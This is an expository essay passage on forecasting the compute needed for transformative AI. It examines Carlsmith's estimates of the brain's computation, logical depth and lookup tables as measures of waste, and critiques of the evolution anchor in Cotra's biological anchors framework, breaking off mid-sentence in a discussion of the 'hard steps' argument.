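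Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026) gives OpenAI's lower bound as n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. With n = 10,000, the textbook method uses 10^12 multiplications and the bound is 5 × 10^8, so the textbook method's waste factor could be at most 2,000. It could be much smaller, because an exponent describes how the number of operations grows with n, and a method with a good exponent may still be slow at practical sizes. The bound also assumes exact answers for arbitrary entries. A neural network may work just as well with approximate answers, which might take less computation.

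### Logical depth

A different approach is to start from the finished object and work out how much computation it must contain. Charles Bennett's logical depth, which he set out in 1988, is the closest formal candidate for a measure that ignores padding. Write the object as a string of symbols x, and let K(x) be the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. Then

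depth of x at significance s = the least running time of any program that prints x and is at most K(x) + s bits long

Because the definition uses the fastest of the nearly shortest programs, a program that repeats its work a thousand times doesn't raise the depth. A million zeros are shallow because a short program prints them quickly. A million random bits are also shallow, because the shortest program contains the bits and simply prints them. Deep strings have short descriptions but take a long time to compute from them. For example, a short program can list the best move in every position of a chess endgame from the rules, but only after a long search.

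The significance parameter s sets how many bits longer than the minimum a program may be. With s = 0, the depth would depend only on the shortest programs, even if a program one bit longer were a trillion times faster. With s in the millions, a program that contains the whole endgame list would qualify, and the depth would fall to the time needed to print the list. Each extra bit halves the chance of producing a program by tossing coins, so s sets how unlikely a shortcut must be before it no longer counts.

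Nobody can compute the depth in general, because nobody can compute K(x). If some program could compute K(x), a program under a million bits could use it to find and print the first string that no program under a million bits can print, which is a contradiction. Depth is also hard to approximate, because finding a faster program lowers the estimate, but finding a shorter one can raise it by disqualifying fast programs that are now too long. A forecaster would not know whether the current estimate was too high or too low.

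Depth is also a property of the output, regardless of the process that produced it. The human genome would have the same depth whether evolution had performed 10^41 operations or 10^50. If anyone knew the genome's depth, dividing the number of operations by the depth would give a kind of waste factor. But that factor would apply only to producing that exact genome, and a forecaster wants to know the least computation that would produce any sufficiently capable system.

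Very short outputs are another problem, because they are always shallow. A program can just print the game-tree search's answer, 3, and its running time does not measure the work of finding that answer.

### The lookup table

Requiring a program to give the right answer for every starting position doesn't rule out such shortcuts, because the program can store all the answers in a table. Such a table exists for any task with a finite number of possible inputs, and each query then takes little more than one lookup.

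Take the multiplication of two numbers between 0 and 9,999. There are 10^8 pairs, so filling the table takes 10^8 multiplications. The average cost per query is

cost of building the table ÷ number of queries + cost of one lookup

If the program answers 10^12 queries, building the table adds only a ten-thousandth of a multiplication to each. If it answers ten, the table adds ten million multiplications to each, and calculating the answers directly would have taken far less computation. Nobody could build or store such a table for Go, although it would look nearly perfect if measured only by operations per move.

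Circuit size does include the storage of a table, because each stored answer generally needs gates. It doesn't include the work of finding the answers, which takes most of the compute in forecasts of training. A program that already contained the final values of all 3 × 10^14 parameters in Cotra's brain-sized model could write them out in about 3 × 10^14 operations, producing the same model as a medium-horizon training run of 3 × 10^34 FLOP. By the least-possible standard, the training run would have a waste factor of about 10^20. But nobody has those values before training, so the figure doesn't help anyone build the model.

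A sensible measure must therefore count the computation needed to find the program as well as to run it. One way is to add the program's length in bits to the base-2 logarithm of its running time. An extra bit of length then counts the same as a doubling of the running time, as it does in Levin's search. Unlike logical depth, the lowest such total is computable in principle, and a program full of stored answers scores badly because it is long.

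This amount of computation is too high for most real searches, because it assumes that the searcher guesses blindly. Errors guide the training of a neural network, and natural selection builds on variants that already work. The computation needed to find a program depends on how much guidance the search gets and what the searcher knew at the start. Cotra's requirement for a given year counts the computation used in the training run but none for what the research team already knows.

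## How much of the brain's activity is useful computation

Cotra's forecast uses the brain mainly through an estimate of its speed, which she puts at 10^15 FLOP/s, drawing on work by Joe Carlsmith, a colleague at Open Philanthropy. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts. He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform any cognitive task the brain can, given the right software, and that it is less than 10% likely that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, calls his figures back-of-the-envelope calculations and warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may lean towards low estimates.

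### What would be enough

*New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, a summary of the work, compares the problem to building a bridge. If an old brick bridge across the same river contains 100,000 bricks, 100,000 bricks are enough, but a better design might need far fewer. If the old bridge is steel, no single number of bricks equals it, but a builder can still work out a number that would be enough.

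An estimate of this kind already leaves out most of the biology. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the compute needed to emulate a brain at different levels of detail. Carlsmith reports that their figures run from 10^15 FLOP/s for a model of whole populations of neurons to 10^43 FLOP/s for the random behaviour of single molecules. Carlsmith uses a version of the deletion test to decide what to leave out. A computer can skip any process inside a cell that never changes the signals the cell sends to other cells.

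The result is a reference algorithm, a model that reproduces the signalling of every cell involved in a task. It may include many operations that the task doesn't need.

### Counting spikes and synapses

Carlsmith gives most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which adds up the cost of modelling the brain's parts. A neuron sends signals as brief electrical pulses, or spikes. When a spike reaches a synapse, the junction with another neuron, it makes that neuron slightly more or less likely to fire. The brain has about 10^11 neurons and between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, and Carlsmith assumes that an average neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second:

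10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses per second

The average firing rate is lower than many older estimates assumed, some of which used 100 spikes a second. Neurons can fire that fast, but spikes take a lot of energy. Carlsmith relies on a 2003 calculation by Lennie, who put the average in the cortex at 0.16 spikes a second and found that an average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Recordings probably overstate the rate, because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. By one estimate, over 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex fire so rarely that researchers may overlook them.

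The low estimate counts 1 FLOP for each spike through a synapse, to add the synapse's strength to the voltage of the receiving cell. The high estimate allows 100 FLOP. This covers Sarpeshkar's model, which uses 40 FLOP to compute how the effect of each spike develops over 20 milliseconds, and leaves a margin for anything else that a single addition misses. Multiplying by an estimated 10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses per second gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

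The model must also calculate when each neuron fires. A very simple rule, applied every 10 milliseconds, takes 100 FLOP/s per neuron. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, a set of equations for the flow of ions through a cell's membrane, takes 120 FLOP every tenth of a millisecond, or about 10^6 FLOP/s per neuron. For 10^11 neurons, the range is again 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. There are thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses, but the model updates neurons continually and synapses only when a spike arrives.

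Carlsmith allows another 1 to 100 FLOP per spike for learning. Several experts favoured the low end because gradient descent, the usual method of training artificial networks, roughly doubles the compute needed to run them. He expects the brain's other signals to add little, since most are slower, rarer or less precise. For instance, a nerve ending may need about 400 spikes to release one packet of neuropeptides, a class of chemical messenger. The total therefore stays between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s.

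This total depends heavily on the decision to ignore idle synapses. Some brain simulations update every synapse 1,000 times a second, which would take 10^17 to 10^18 updates a second for the whole brain. At the firing rates Carlsmith uses, at least 99.9% of those updates would process no spike. He regards this as an engineering problem, like the many multiplications by zero that AI chips perform. But if a synapse changes in important ways between spikes, some of those updates would be useful.

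### One neuron as a deep network

The mechanistic range may be far too low if single neurons do complicated computations. In a 2020 preprint, Beniaguev and colleagues trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron. The network that succeeded had seven layers with 128 channels each. It predicted the model neuron's spikes to the millisecond and explained 94.6% of the variation in its voltage.

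Carlsmith calculated the compute needed to run the seven-layer network. The first layer performs about 5.7 million multiply-and-add steps for each millisecond of the neuron's activity, and the other six perform about 3.4 million. He rounds the total to 10 million. With two FLOP per step and 1,000 milliseconds in a second, that is 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s for one neuron and 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons. The figure for one neuron is 20,000 times the one he uses for a Hodgkin-Huxley model.

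Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors. When the team removed their effects from the simulated neuron, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

The experiment suggests, but doesn't establish, that a neuron does 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s of useful work. Beniaguev and colleagues presented the network's size as an upper bound and thought a smaller network might well exist. The network was also matched to a simulated neuron rather than a real one, and behaviour may not depend on every millisecond of a neuron's voltage. Carlsmith adds that a system can be hard to predict without being a powerful computer. Predicting a hurricane may take a supercomputer, but nobody could use the hurricane to do the supercomputer's other work. Beniaguev's team proposed a good test, in which researchers would try to teach a real neuron a task that a network of this size can do, such as recognising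 handwritten digits. If a neuron could learn it, much of the neuron's complexity would clearly be useful.

The structure of neurons is another reason to expect a lower compute requirement. Much of the extra computation would take place in the dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs. If a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs and applies one threshold, at 1 FLOP per addition and 10 for the threshold, it uses 1,010 FLOP. If the inputs arrive on ten branches and each branch applies its own threshold before passing on its result, the total rises only to 1,120 FLOP. A tree can't have more branching points than inputs, which limits the increase to a factor of about 11. The limit is weaker if branches must be updated every millisecond but synapses only when spikes arrive. A hundred branches could then increase the compute needed a hundredfold.

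### Scaling up from the retina

Another approach is to find a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, measure how much computation the computer uses, and scale up to the whole brain. Carlsmith calls this the functional method. Moravec used it for his early estimate, starting from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He assumed that the retina's job is to detect edges and motion, and calculated that a computer could do this with 10^9 operations a second.

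The whole brain is 10^3 to 10^6 times larger than the retina, depending on whether the comparison uses mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy. Carlsmith multiplies Moravec's estimate for the retina by these factors and gets 10^12 to 10^15 operations a second for the whole brain. Moravec's own estimate for the brain is within this range, though Yudkowsky reports it as 10^13 and Carlsmith as 10^14.

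Moravec's method doesn't depend on how the retina does its job. If it takes a thousand cells to detect one edge, he counts only the arithmetic needed to detect it. His estimate is therefore closer to a count of useful operations than a tally of spikes would be, provided he identified the retina's job correctly. He probably left some of it out, because the retina also anticipates motion, adapts to different lighting and signals when an expected stimulus fails to appear.

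More recent artificial networks imitate the retina's output more closely by predicting the firing of the cells that send signals down the optic nerve, but they need far more computation. Carlsmith estimates that networks of this type would need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for a whole retina, which scales up to 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the brain. The retina figure is 10,000 to 100,000 times Moravec's. An unknown share of the difference is work that Moravec missed, and some is probably waste in the networks, since their designers weren't trying to minimize the number of operations.

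Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computation is two thousand times Moravec's 10^13, mostly because Kurzweil assumed too high a firing rate. He multiplied 10^14 synapses by 200 calculations a second. With Carlsmith's firing rate and 1 FLOP per spike, the same synapses account for only 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, which agrees with Moravec's estimate. The gap is therefore weak evidence that counting synapses exaggerates the brain's useful work and that Moravec's method corrects for this, because most of it comes from counting spikes that never happen rather than useless ones.

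Carlsmith also based an estimate on the visual cortex, the region that processes signals from the eyes. EfficientNet-B2, an image-recognition network, uses 10^9 FLOP to classify a picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching that rate takes 10^10 FLOP/s. In his middle case, he assumes that fully human performance would need 100 times more, or 10^12 FLOP/s, and that this work occupies 1% of the visual cortex, or between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain. Scaling up to the whole brain gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. He describes these assumptions as "very made-up", and varying them gives results from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

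### Limits from energy and communication

Physics offers a possible ceiling. Landauer's principle states that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, this comes to

1.38 × 10^−23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10^−21 joules per bit

A brain runs on about 20 watts, which is enough for at most 7 × 10^21 bit erasures a second. If each FLOP erased only one bit, a perfectly efficient computer using the same power could perform 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith lowers this to about 10^21 for 8-bit arithmetic, and to about 10^19 for multipliers designed like those in current chips.

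Carlsmith calls this the limit method, but it doesn't set a strict limit on the compute needed to match a brain. In theory, a machine can carry out a long computation while erasing very few bits if it keeps enough information to run each step backwards. A brain that worked this way could do the equivalent of more than 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s on 20 watts. Carlsmith thinks this is unlikely, partly because several experts were confident that the brain erases far more bits than the number of FLOP needed to match it.

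The communication method estimates the brain's computing speed from how much information it moves. The research group AI Impacts treated each spike through a synapse as one step along a connection, which gave 2 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 steps a second. The supercomputers they examined performed 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each step per second, which implies 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, instead compared the brain with a single V100, a graphics chip that performs about 10^14 FLOP/s. He thought the brain could move no more information than the chip, which suggests 10^14 FLOP/s or less. Carlsmith checked neither estimate. Both depend on the assumption that the brain has the same ratio of computation to communication as the machine it is compared with.

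| Method | Starting point | FLOP/s for a whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Spikes, firing decisions and learning | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Functional | Moravec's edge and motion detection | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Functional | Networks that imitate the retina | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Functional | Image recognition in the visual cortex | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Limit | 20 watts and Landauer's principle | At most 10^19 to 7 × 10^21 |
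| Communication | Comparison with one graphics chip | 10^14 or less |
| Communication | Comparison with supercomputers | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

### Why the count could be too high

The mechanistic method can greatly overcount when applied to a computer. A V100 has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and runs at about 10^9 cycles a second. Carlsmith imagines someone who doesn't understand the chip and allows 1 FLOP per transistor per cycle. That person would estimate 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times what the chip can deliver. The chip needs many transistors for a single multiplication, so the gap doesn't mean that they are idle or redundant. Someone who counts synapses could also be mistakenly treating each component as if it performed a whole operation.

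A locust neuron that helps the insect avoid collisions is a biological example. Researchers think the electrical activity in its branches and cell body carries out a few mathematical operations, including a logarithm and a multiplication. A program could perform these operations in a handful of steps without simulating the cell.

Finding such shortcuts requires knowing what a circuit is for, and nobody knows this for most of the brain. Better recordings might not be enough to find out. In 2017 Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated 6502, a simple microprocessor in which they could observe and change anything. The methods revealed interesting patterns but did not explain how the chip processes information.

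Removing whole regions seems to save much less computation. The cerebellum contains about 80% of the brain's neurons but accounts for only about 10% of its mass and probably a small share of its synapses, so leaving it out would hardly change a count of spikes through synapses. A few people are born without a cerebellum, and some of them are only mildly affected, but many have trouble with movement, which suggests that it does useful work. Carlsmith doubts that large regions are unnecessary, because a brain uses a lot of energy and natural selection would tend to remove tissue that did nothing.

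Overall, he finds the arguments for a figure below his range more persuasive than those for a figure above it. He also points out that it is generally easier to show that some amount of computation is enough for a task than to show that the task requires that much.

### Yudkowsky's case for a cheaper mind

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky claims that a mind could work with fewer operations than the brain usefully performs. As evidence, he points to the brain's slow steps, noisy parts and energy use, and to how new its software is.

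The argument from slow steps is sound in principle, as the choice between full search and pruning showed, but a few sequential steps can avoid most of the extra operations. Finding a name in an alphabetical list of a million names takes about 20 comparisons if each one halves the list, and a million if they must all happen at once. With two steps it takes only about 2,000, half to find the right block of 1,000 names and half to search it. Yudkowsky cites a rule of thumb that the brain has time for up to 100 sequential steps even in a quick act of perception, which is more than enough for the 20-step search. Slowness therefore forces extra operations only when the method with the fewest operations has more dependent steps than the time allows. Such tasks exist, but the argument doesn't show how much of human thought consists of them.

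The argument from noise has more direct evidence. The neuroscientist Markus Meister told Carlsmith that the brain uses huge numbers of neurons to represent the same variable, probably because one neuron can't do it reliably. Recordings from living animals fit this view, since about ten variables can often summarise the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons. A program on exact hardware might track those variables directly instead of simulating individual neurons. It is unclear how much computation this would save, because the interactions between ten variables can still take a lot of computation to work out.

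Yudkowsky argues that evolution has had little time to improve the brain's algorithms for general intelligence. He contrasts them with ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes most of the cell's fuel, which is over 1.5 billion years old and may be close to 100% efficient. Kempes and colleagues found in 2017 that protein synthesis, another ancient process, is also efficient, using only about ten times the energy of the Landauer bound. The comparison makes it plausible that the brain's methods of reasoning are far from the best possible, but it doesn't show how far, because nobody knows how quickly evolution improves an algorithm. Christiano expected that for at least some tasks, the brain uses most of its resources and a method close to the most efficient one. A machine that had to do everything a brain can do would need nearly as much computation for those tasks as the brain uses, but a transformative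 model might not need to do them.

### The gap from the thermodynamic limit

To be ready for its next spike, a neuron has to pump thousands of ions across each stretch of its membrane. From this, Yudkowsky concludes that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit for its temperature. At that efficiency, 20 watts would support the equivalent of about 10^16 bit erasures a second, compared with the 7 × 10^21 that Landauer's principle allows. Laughlin and colleagues calculated in 1998 that synapses and cells use 10^5 to 10^8 times the thermodynamic minimum, a range that includes Yudkowsky's factor of half a million.

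Jacob Cannell, who has written at length on the brain's efficiency, considers this a critical flaw in Yudkowsky's case. He argues that the Landauer bound is the wrong standard for a machine whose signals have to be fast and reliable, and that the brain is already near the limit of efficiency by a realistic standard.

The physics supports at least part of this reply. Suppose a switch holds a bit in place with an energy barrier E and loses that energy every time it operates. Random heat will overcome the barrier with a probability of roughly e^(−E/kT). If E is only the Landauer minimum of kT ln 2, that probability is one half, so the bit is random. Reducing errors to one in 10^15 takes about 35 kT, or 50 times the minimum. Cannell puts the practical limit for reliable switching in chips at about 10^−18 joules, which is over 300 times the minimum. That would account for a factor of 300 in Yudkowsky's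 half million and leave about 1,500. For the brain to be near its limit, most of the remaining factor would have to come from the energy needed to send signals quickly from one place to another.

Even if Cannell is right about all of this, efficient use of energy doesn't imply economical use of operations. On a chip that performs every addition with the least energy physics allows, the program that repeats the same sum a thousand times still wastes 99.9% of its additions. The two kinds of efficiency multiply:

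energy used ÷ least possible energy = (operations performed ÷ operations needed) × (energy per operation ÷ least energy per operation)

The first factor on the right is the waste factor, and the second describes only the hardware. Yudkowsky's half-million figure concerns the second factor, because it comes from the energy used to pump ions. It supports the claim that better hardware could run the same computation on less power, but not the claim that the computation contains unnecessary steps. Cannell's reply also concerns the second factor. If Cannell is right, the half-million figure is refuted, but the arguments about slow steps, noise and young software are unaffected.

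The brain's energy use provides some indirect evidence about the waste factor. Spikes use a lot of energy, so an animal that could think equally well with fewer of them would need less food, and natural selection should favour it. This pressure probably removes waste that a small mutation can fix, such as neurons that fire for no reason. It is much less likely to replace one algorithm with a completely different one, because the intermediate stages might work worse than either. In the game tree example, selection might stop a full search from scoring positions twice but never lead to pruning.

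Measurements of the brain's energy use also don't show how much of its activity is useful computation. In Lennie's breakdown for the neocortex, as Carlsmith reports it, 28% of the energy keeps resting neurons ready to fire, 13% produces spikes, and another 13% restores the balance of ions afterwards. Spikes therefore account for about a quarter of the energy, but some may contribute nothing to a computation, while a resting neuron may contribute by staying silent. The breakdown may also miss a lot of activity. Moore and colleagues (2017) recorded five to ten times as many spikes in dendrites as in cell bodies and suggested that dendritic spikes could dominate the energy use of neural tissue.

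### Small outputs from large computations

Human behaviour contains little information. Meister estimated that people produce about 10 to 40 bits a second in various motor tasks. If the brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s, it uses between 2.5 × 10^13 and 10^14 FLOP for each bit of behaviour, which seems excessive.

But a short answer can require a lot of computation. Carlsmith gives the example of RSA-240, a number about 800 bits long that is the product of two primes. Finding the primes took about 900 years of processing on a 2.1 GHz core, or roughly 7 × 10^16 clock cycles for each bit of the number. No known method would have found them with a tiny fraction of that computation. Much of what a brain does in a given second may also serve later behaviour, for example by forming memories.

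The chess program's choice of one of 35 moves conveys about five bits, with or without pruning, so someone who saw only the move could not tell which search had produced it. Similarly, the brain's low rate of behavioural output does not reduce the uncertainty about its waste factor.

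## How much of evolution's computation was needed

The evolution anchor adds up estimates of the computation done by every nervous system since the first neurons, so it includes the uncertainty about how much computation a single brain does. It also depends on how many animals there were, what their activity contributed to human intelligence, and whether the evolution of intelligence on Earth was unusually lucky.

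### Where 10^41 comes from

Cotra calculated her estimate of 10^41 FLOP by multiplying three round numbers: 10^16 seconds, 10^21 animals and 10^4 FLOP/s per animal. The first neurons appeared about a billion years ago, or 3 × 10^16 seconds, which she rounded down. To choose a typical animal, she compared humans with the smallest animals. Seven billion human brains at 10^15 FLOP/s each perform about 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, almost as much as the 10^25 FLOP/s she assigned to all animals at a typical moment in the past. But the human population was far smaller for nearly all of history, while the number of animals with tiny nervous systems probably stayed about the same. She therefore used a nematode worm as the average "ancestor", although most of the animals she counted left no living descendants.

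Human brains contribute almost nothing to the total. Before farming there were fewer than 10 million people, whose brains together performed at most 10^22 FLOP/s. Over 300,000 years, or 10^13 seconds, that comes to 10^35 FLOP, a millionth of the anchor.

Shulman and Bostrom had already made a similar calculation from insects in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). They assumed 10^19 insects with 10^5 neurons each, as many as a fruit fly has, for a total of 10^24 neurons. They raised this to 10^25 to cover other animals, such as birds, mammals and small crustaceans. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP/s, a more abstract one might take 1 FLOP/s, and a very detailed one takes about 10^10 FLOP/s.

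They then estimated that simulating a billion years of these neurons in one year would take 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so the totals are 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP. The low end looks about a thousand times too low, because running 10^25 neurons a billion times faster than real time takes 10^34 FLOP/s even at 1 FLOP/s per neuron.

At 1,000 FLOP/s per neuron, Shulman and Bostrom's method gives 3 × 10^44 FLOP, about 3,000 times Cotra's evolution anchor. The best-studied nematode, *C. elegans*, has 302 neurons, so Cotra's figures imply about 3 × 10^23 neurons at 33 FLOP/s each. Shulman and Bostrom's estimate is higher because it assumes about 33 times as many neurons, 30 times as much computation per neuron and three times as many seconds.

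It is also unclear which animals account for most of the computation. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander agrees that everything except nematodes is negligible, but that depends on how many neurons an insect has. If a neuron takes the same computation in both, insects with 10^5 neurons each would do three times as much computation as the nematodes. But Shulman and Bostrom chose that number to be on the high side, and most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand neurons. At 3,000 neurons each, all the insects together would have a tenth as many neurons as the nematodes.

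### Reasons to count less

Natural selection favoured whatever helped animals reproduce, and Shulman and Bostrom think only a small part of it favoured intelligence. Much of it went into contests such as that between parasites and immune systems. A larger brain also uses more energy and takes longer to mature, and in a dangerous environment an animal may die before its ability to learn pays off. An engineer running an evolutionary search can reward intelligence directly.

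They add that engineers can run computers on electricity and don't need to reinvent the chemistry that powers cells. This is a good reason to ignore the billions of years before neurons, but the evolution anchor already excludes them, so subtracting them from its estimate of 10^41 FLOP would count the same reduction twice.

Evolution is also inefficient because selection gets little information from each life. Suppose a worm lives for 10^6 seconds, about 12 days. Its nervous system performs 10^10 FLOP in that time, but this activity affects evolution only through the number of offspring the worm leaves. Shulman and Bostrom consider it plausible that a purpose-built test could measure an animal's competence with far fewer operations than a lifetime of neural activity. If 1,000 seconds of well-chosen tasks were as informative as the worm's whole life, the computation would fall by a factor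 of 1,000. The inefficiency is much greater for humans, whose generations last 20 years or more, but shortening them would hardly change evolution's total computation because humans account for so little of it.

Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and doesn't exploit the tendency of similar mutations to have similar effects. Neural network training wastes much less computation. Measuring the separate effects of a million parameters by changing them one at a time takes about a million runs. Gradient methods calculate all million effects with roughly as much computation as three runs. The advantage over evolution is smaller than this suggests, because a population tries many mutations at once and sexual reproduction can combine the good ones. Gradient methods also need a score that changes smoothly with the parameters, which not every task provides.

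Evolution can get stuck on a poor design, but engineers running their own search may notice the problem and change the search, or set a series of gradually harder tests that leads past the obstacle.

Shulman and Bostrom think engineers could avoid these inefficiencies fairly easily, which makes them waste under the best-known definition as well as the least-possible one. But they found no basis for estimating the total saving, and wrote that it "could be 5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude". Savings of those sizes would reduce 10^41 FLOP to 10^36, 10^31 or 10^16 FLOP. At Cotra's central estimate, one human brain performs 10^16 FLOP in ten seconds, so a saving of 25 orders of magnitude makes sense only for totals near the top of Shulman and Bostrom's range. Cotra ruled out requirements below 10^23 FLOP, which limits the saving on her anchor to 18 orders of magnitude.

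A comparison with GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, also suggests that much of evolution's computation wasn't needed. Ahuja and Schmidt's 2023 review of criticisms, *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, cites Epoch AI's estimate that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. By the anchor's count, the world's animals performed that many operations every two seconds. It is hard to believe that two seconds of worm activity contributed as much towards intelligence as the whole training run. The comparison doesn't give a waste factor, though, because nobody knows how many seconds of worm activity would have contributed as much.

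### The cost of an environment

The anchor counts only the computation inside nervous systems. Evolution took place in an existing physical world, but anyone who repeated it on a computer would have to simulate one. The forecaster Nuño Sempere argues that the anchor may therefore be too low to serve as an upper bound.

Ahuja and Schmidt calculated how much computation two of his examples would take. The recommended hardware for the video game Minecraft performs about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, and a supercomputer that simulated the Earth's atmosphere could reach 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Running them for 10^16 seconds would take 5 × 10^27 and 4 × 10^29 FLOP respectively, both negligible compared with 10^41.

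However, neither example contains 10^21 animals. The anchor's 10^25 FLOP/s is only 10^4 FLOP/s per worm, although it is 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s per square metre of the Earth's surface, which sounds ample for a detailed simulation. If simulating each worm's surroundings takes more than 10^4 FLOP/s, the environment needs more computation than the nervous systems do. Giving every worm its own computer running Minecraft would raise the total to 5 × 10^48 FLOP.

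Cotra expected the environment to need much less computation than the model. A model that works only with text, code or images hardly needs an environment. As she understood it, running a video game takes about as much computation as running the agent that plays it, so including the game would only double the total. She saw no reason for environments to grow faster than agents, and thought abstract mathematical worlds might take little computation yet be rich enough to train very intelligent agents. She thought text, images and worlds like these would probably be enough to train a transformative model, but she was not confident.

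Her answer is convincing for a team that can choose how to train its model, but less convincing as a defence of the claim that 10^41 FLOP would be enough to repeat evolution, because text and simple games are nothing like the conditions in which animals evolved. Ahuja and Schmidt draw this distinction between the computation evolution used and the computation people would need for an evolution-like search. They spent about 20 hours trying to improve on Sempere's figures and found no reliable way to decide how large and detailed the simulated world should be, or which periods to skip. They also realised that simulating a smaller world with fewer animals would defeat the purpose of the anchor, since the computation required would depend on guesses about what evolution could have done without.

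Copying nature in full would take far more computation. A blogger who writes as Meandering Moose assumed 1 FLOP per second for each atom, 10^28 atoms in a person, 10^10 people, and a factor of 10^6 for other life and the surroundings. Over 10^16 seconds, this gives 10^60 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt think the figure for each atom is much too low and the factor of 10^6 is arbitrary. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that anyone would need such realism, because an environment designed to reward abstract reasoning should work better than a copy of nature, which also rewards fast reflexes and sharp eyesight.

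Jennifer Lin, another critic in the review, points out that a rerun would also need simulated bodies and a range of possible brain designs as wide as the one evolution explored. She expects both to increase the computation required but gives no figures.

### An estimate from sunlight

Another way to bound the total is to start from energy, which avoids counting animals. The researcher Ege Erdil treats the Earth as a computer that runs on about 4 × 10^24 joules a year. At a temperature of 3 kelvin, Landauer's principle would allow about 10^47 bit erasures a year. As Ahuja and Schmidt report, he then makes these deductions:

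- two to three orders of magnitude because each FLOP takes 100 to 1,000 erasures
- four to five because real systems fall short of the Landauer limit
- two to three because most of the energy played no part in evolution
- two because the Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin

About 10^36 FLOP a year remain, or 10^45 over a billion years.

Ahuja and Schmidt think this figure easily covers all neural activity. It doesn't cover a simulated environment, because simulating a physical process can take more energy than the process itself. They tried to narrow the estimate by replacing the Landauer limit with the efficiency of a human brain or a whole human body, assuming that either does more computation per joule than the planet does on average.

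| Efficiency assumed | Lower estimate (FLOP) | Best guess (FLOP) | Upper estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer limit | 6 × 10^35 | 6 × 10^41 | 6 × 10^46 |
| Human brain | 2 × 10^36 | 9 × 10^37 | 6 × 10^40 |
| Human body | 2 × 10^35 | 2 × 10^37 | 2 × 10^40 |

They conclude that a reader who accepts both Cotra's framework and the energy method might lower the upper bound from 10^41 to about 2 × 10^40 FLOP. This change is small compared with the width of the ranges, and the bound is less certain than the physics behind it. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts performs 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. At that rate, a billion years of the Earth's energy would support 2 × 10^47 FLOP. An upper estimate of 6 × 10^40 must therefore include other deductions that lower the total more than a millionfold, and those are matters of judgement.

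In their review, Ahuja and Schmidt say that the conversion from energy to FLOP "might be fundamentally flawed", and they doubt that FLOP is a suitable unit for what evolution did. They suggest that readers who share these doubts give less weight to the evolution anchor, or to biological anchors in general. Marius Hobbhahn, whose critique they include, gives the evolution anchor a weight of 3% instead of Cotra's 10% because he considers evolutionary algorithms inefficient.

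### Whether Earth was lucky

Even a perfect count of the operations on Earth might underestimate the compute needed to repeat evolution's result. Every civilisation that evolved will find that evolution produced intelligence on its own planet, whether that happens on most planets with life or on one in 10^1,000. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect. If evolution produced intelligence on only one such planet in a thousand, a thousand reruns at 10^41 FLOP each would yield about one success, for an expected total of 10^44 FLOP.

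Philosophers disagree about how much we can infer from the existence of an observer. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were picked at random from all observers of some kind, such as evolved intelligent beings. All such beings come from planets where intelligence evolved, so our existence is no evidence that this is common. The self-indication assumption adds that a hypothesis becomes more likely in proportion to the number of observers like us it predicts. Someone who initially thought the two cases equally likely would then consider the one where intelligence evolves easily about 10^1,000 times more likely. That would rule out extremely low odds, though intelligence could still evolve some orders of magnitude less often than once per solar system. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from so little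 evidence.

Without the self-indication assumption, the answer depends on the history of life. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, a tiny wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system, lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses have since developed memory and tool use independently, as have crows and elephants, so getting from a simple nervous system to these abilities probably didn't take extraordinary luck. But the common ancestor already had neurons, which may have been hard to evolve. Also, no other lineage has reached human-level intelligence, although humans may have prevented this by occupying the niche first.

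The timing of evolution provides further evidence. Define a hard step as one that would take longer on average than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing n such steps within a time t is roughly proportional to t^n. Suppose the Earth has 1.1 billion habitable years left out of 5.5 billion. With seven hard steps, the share of successful planets that finish as early as ours did is

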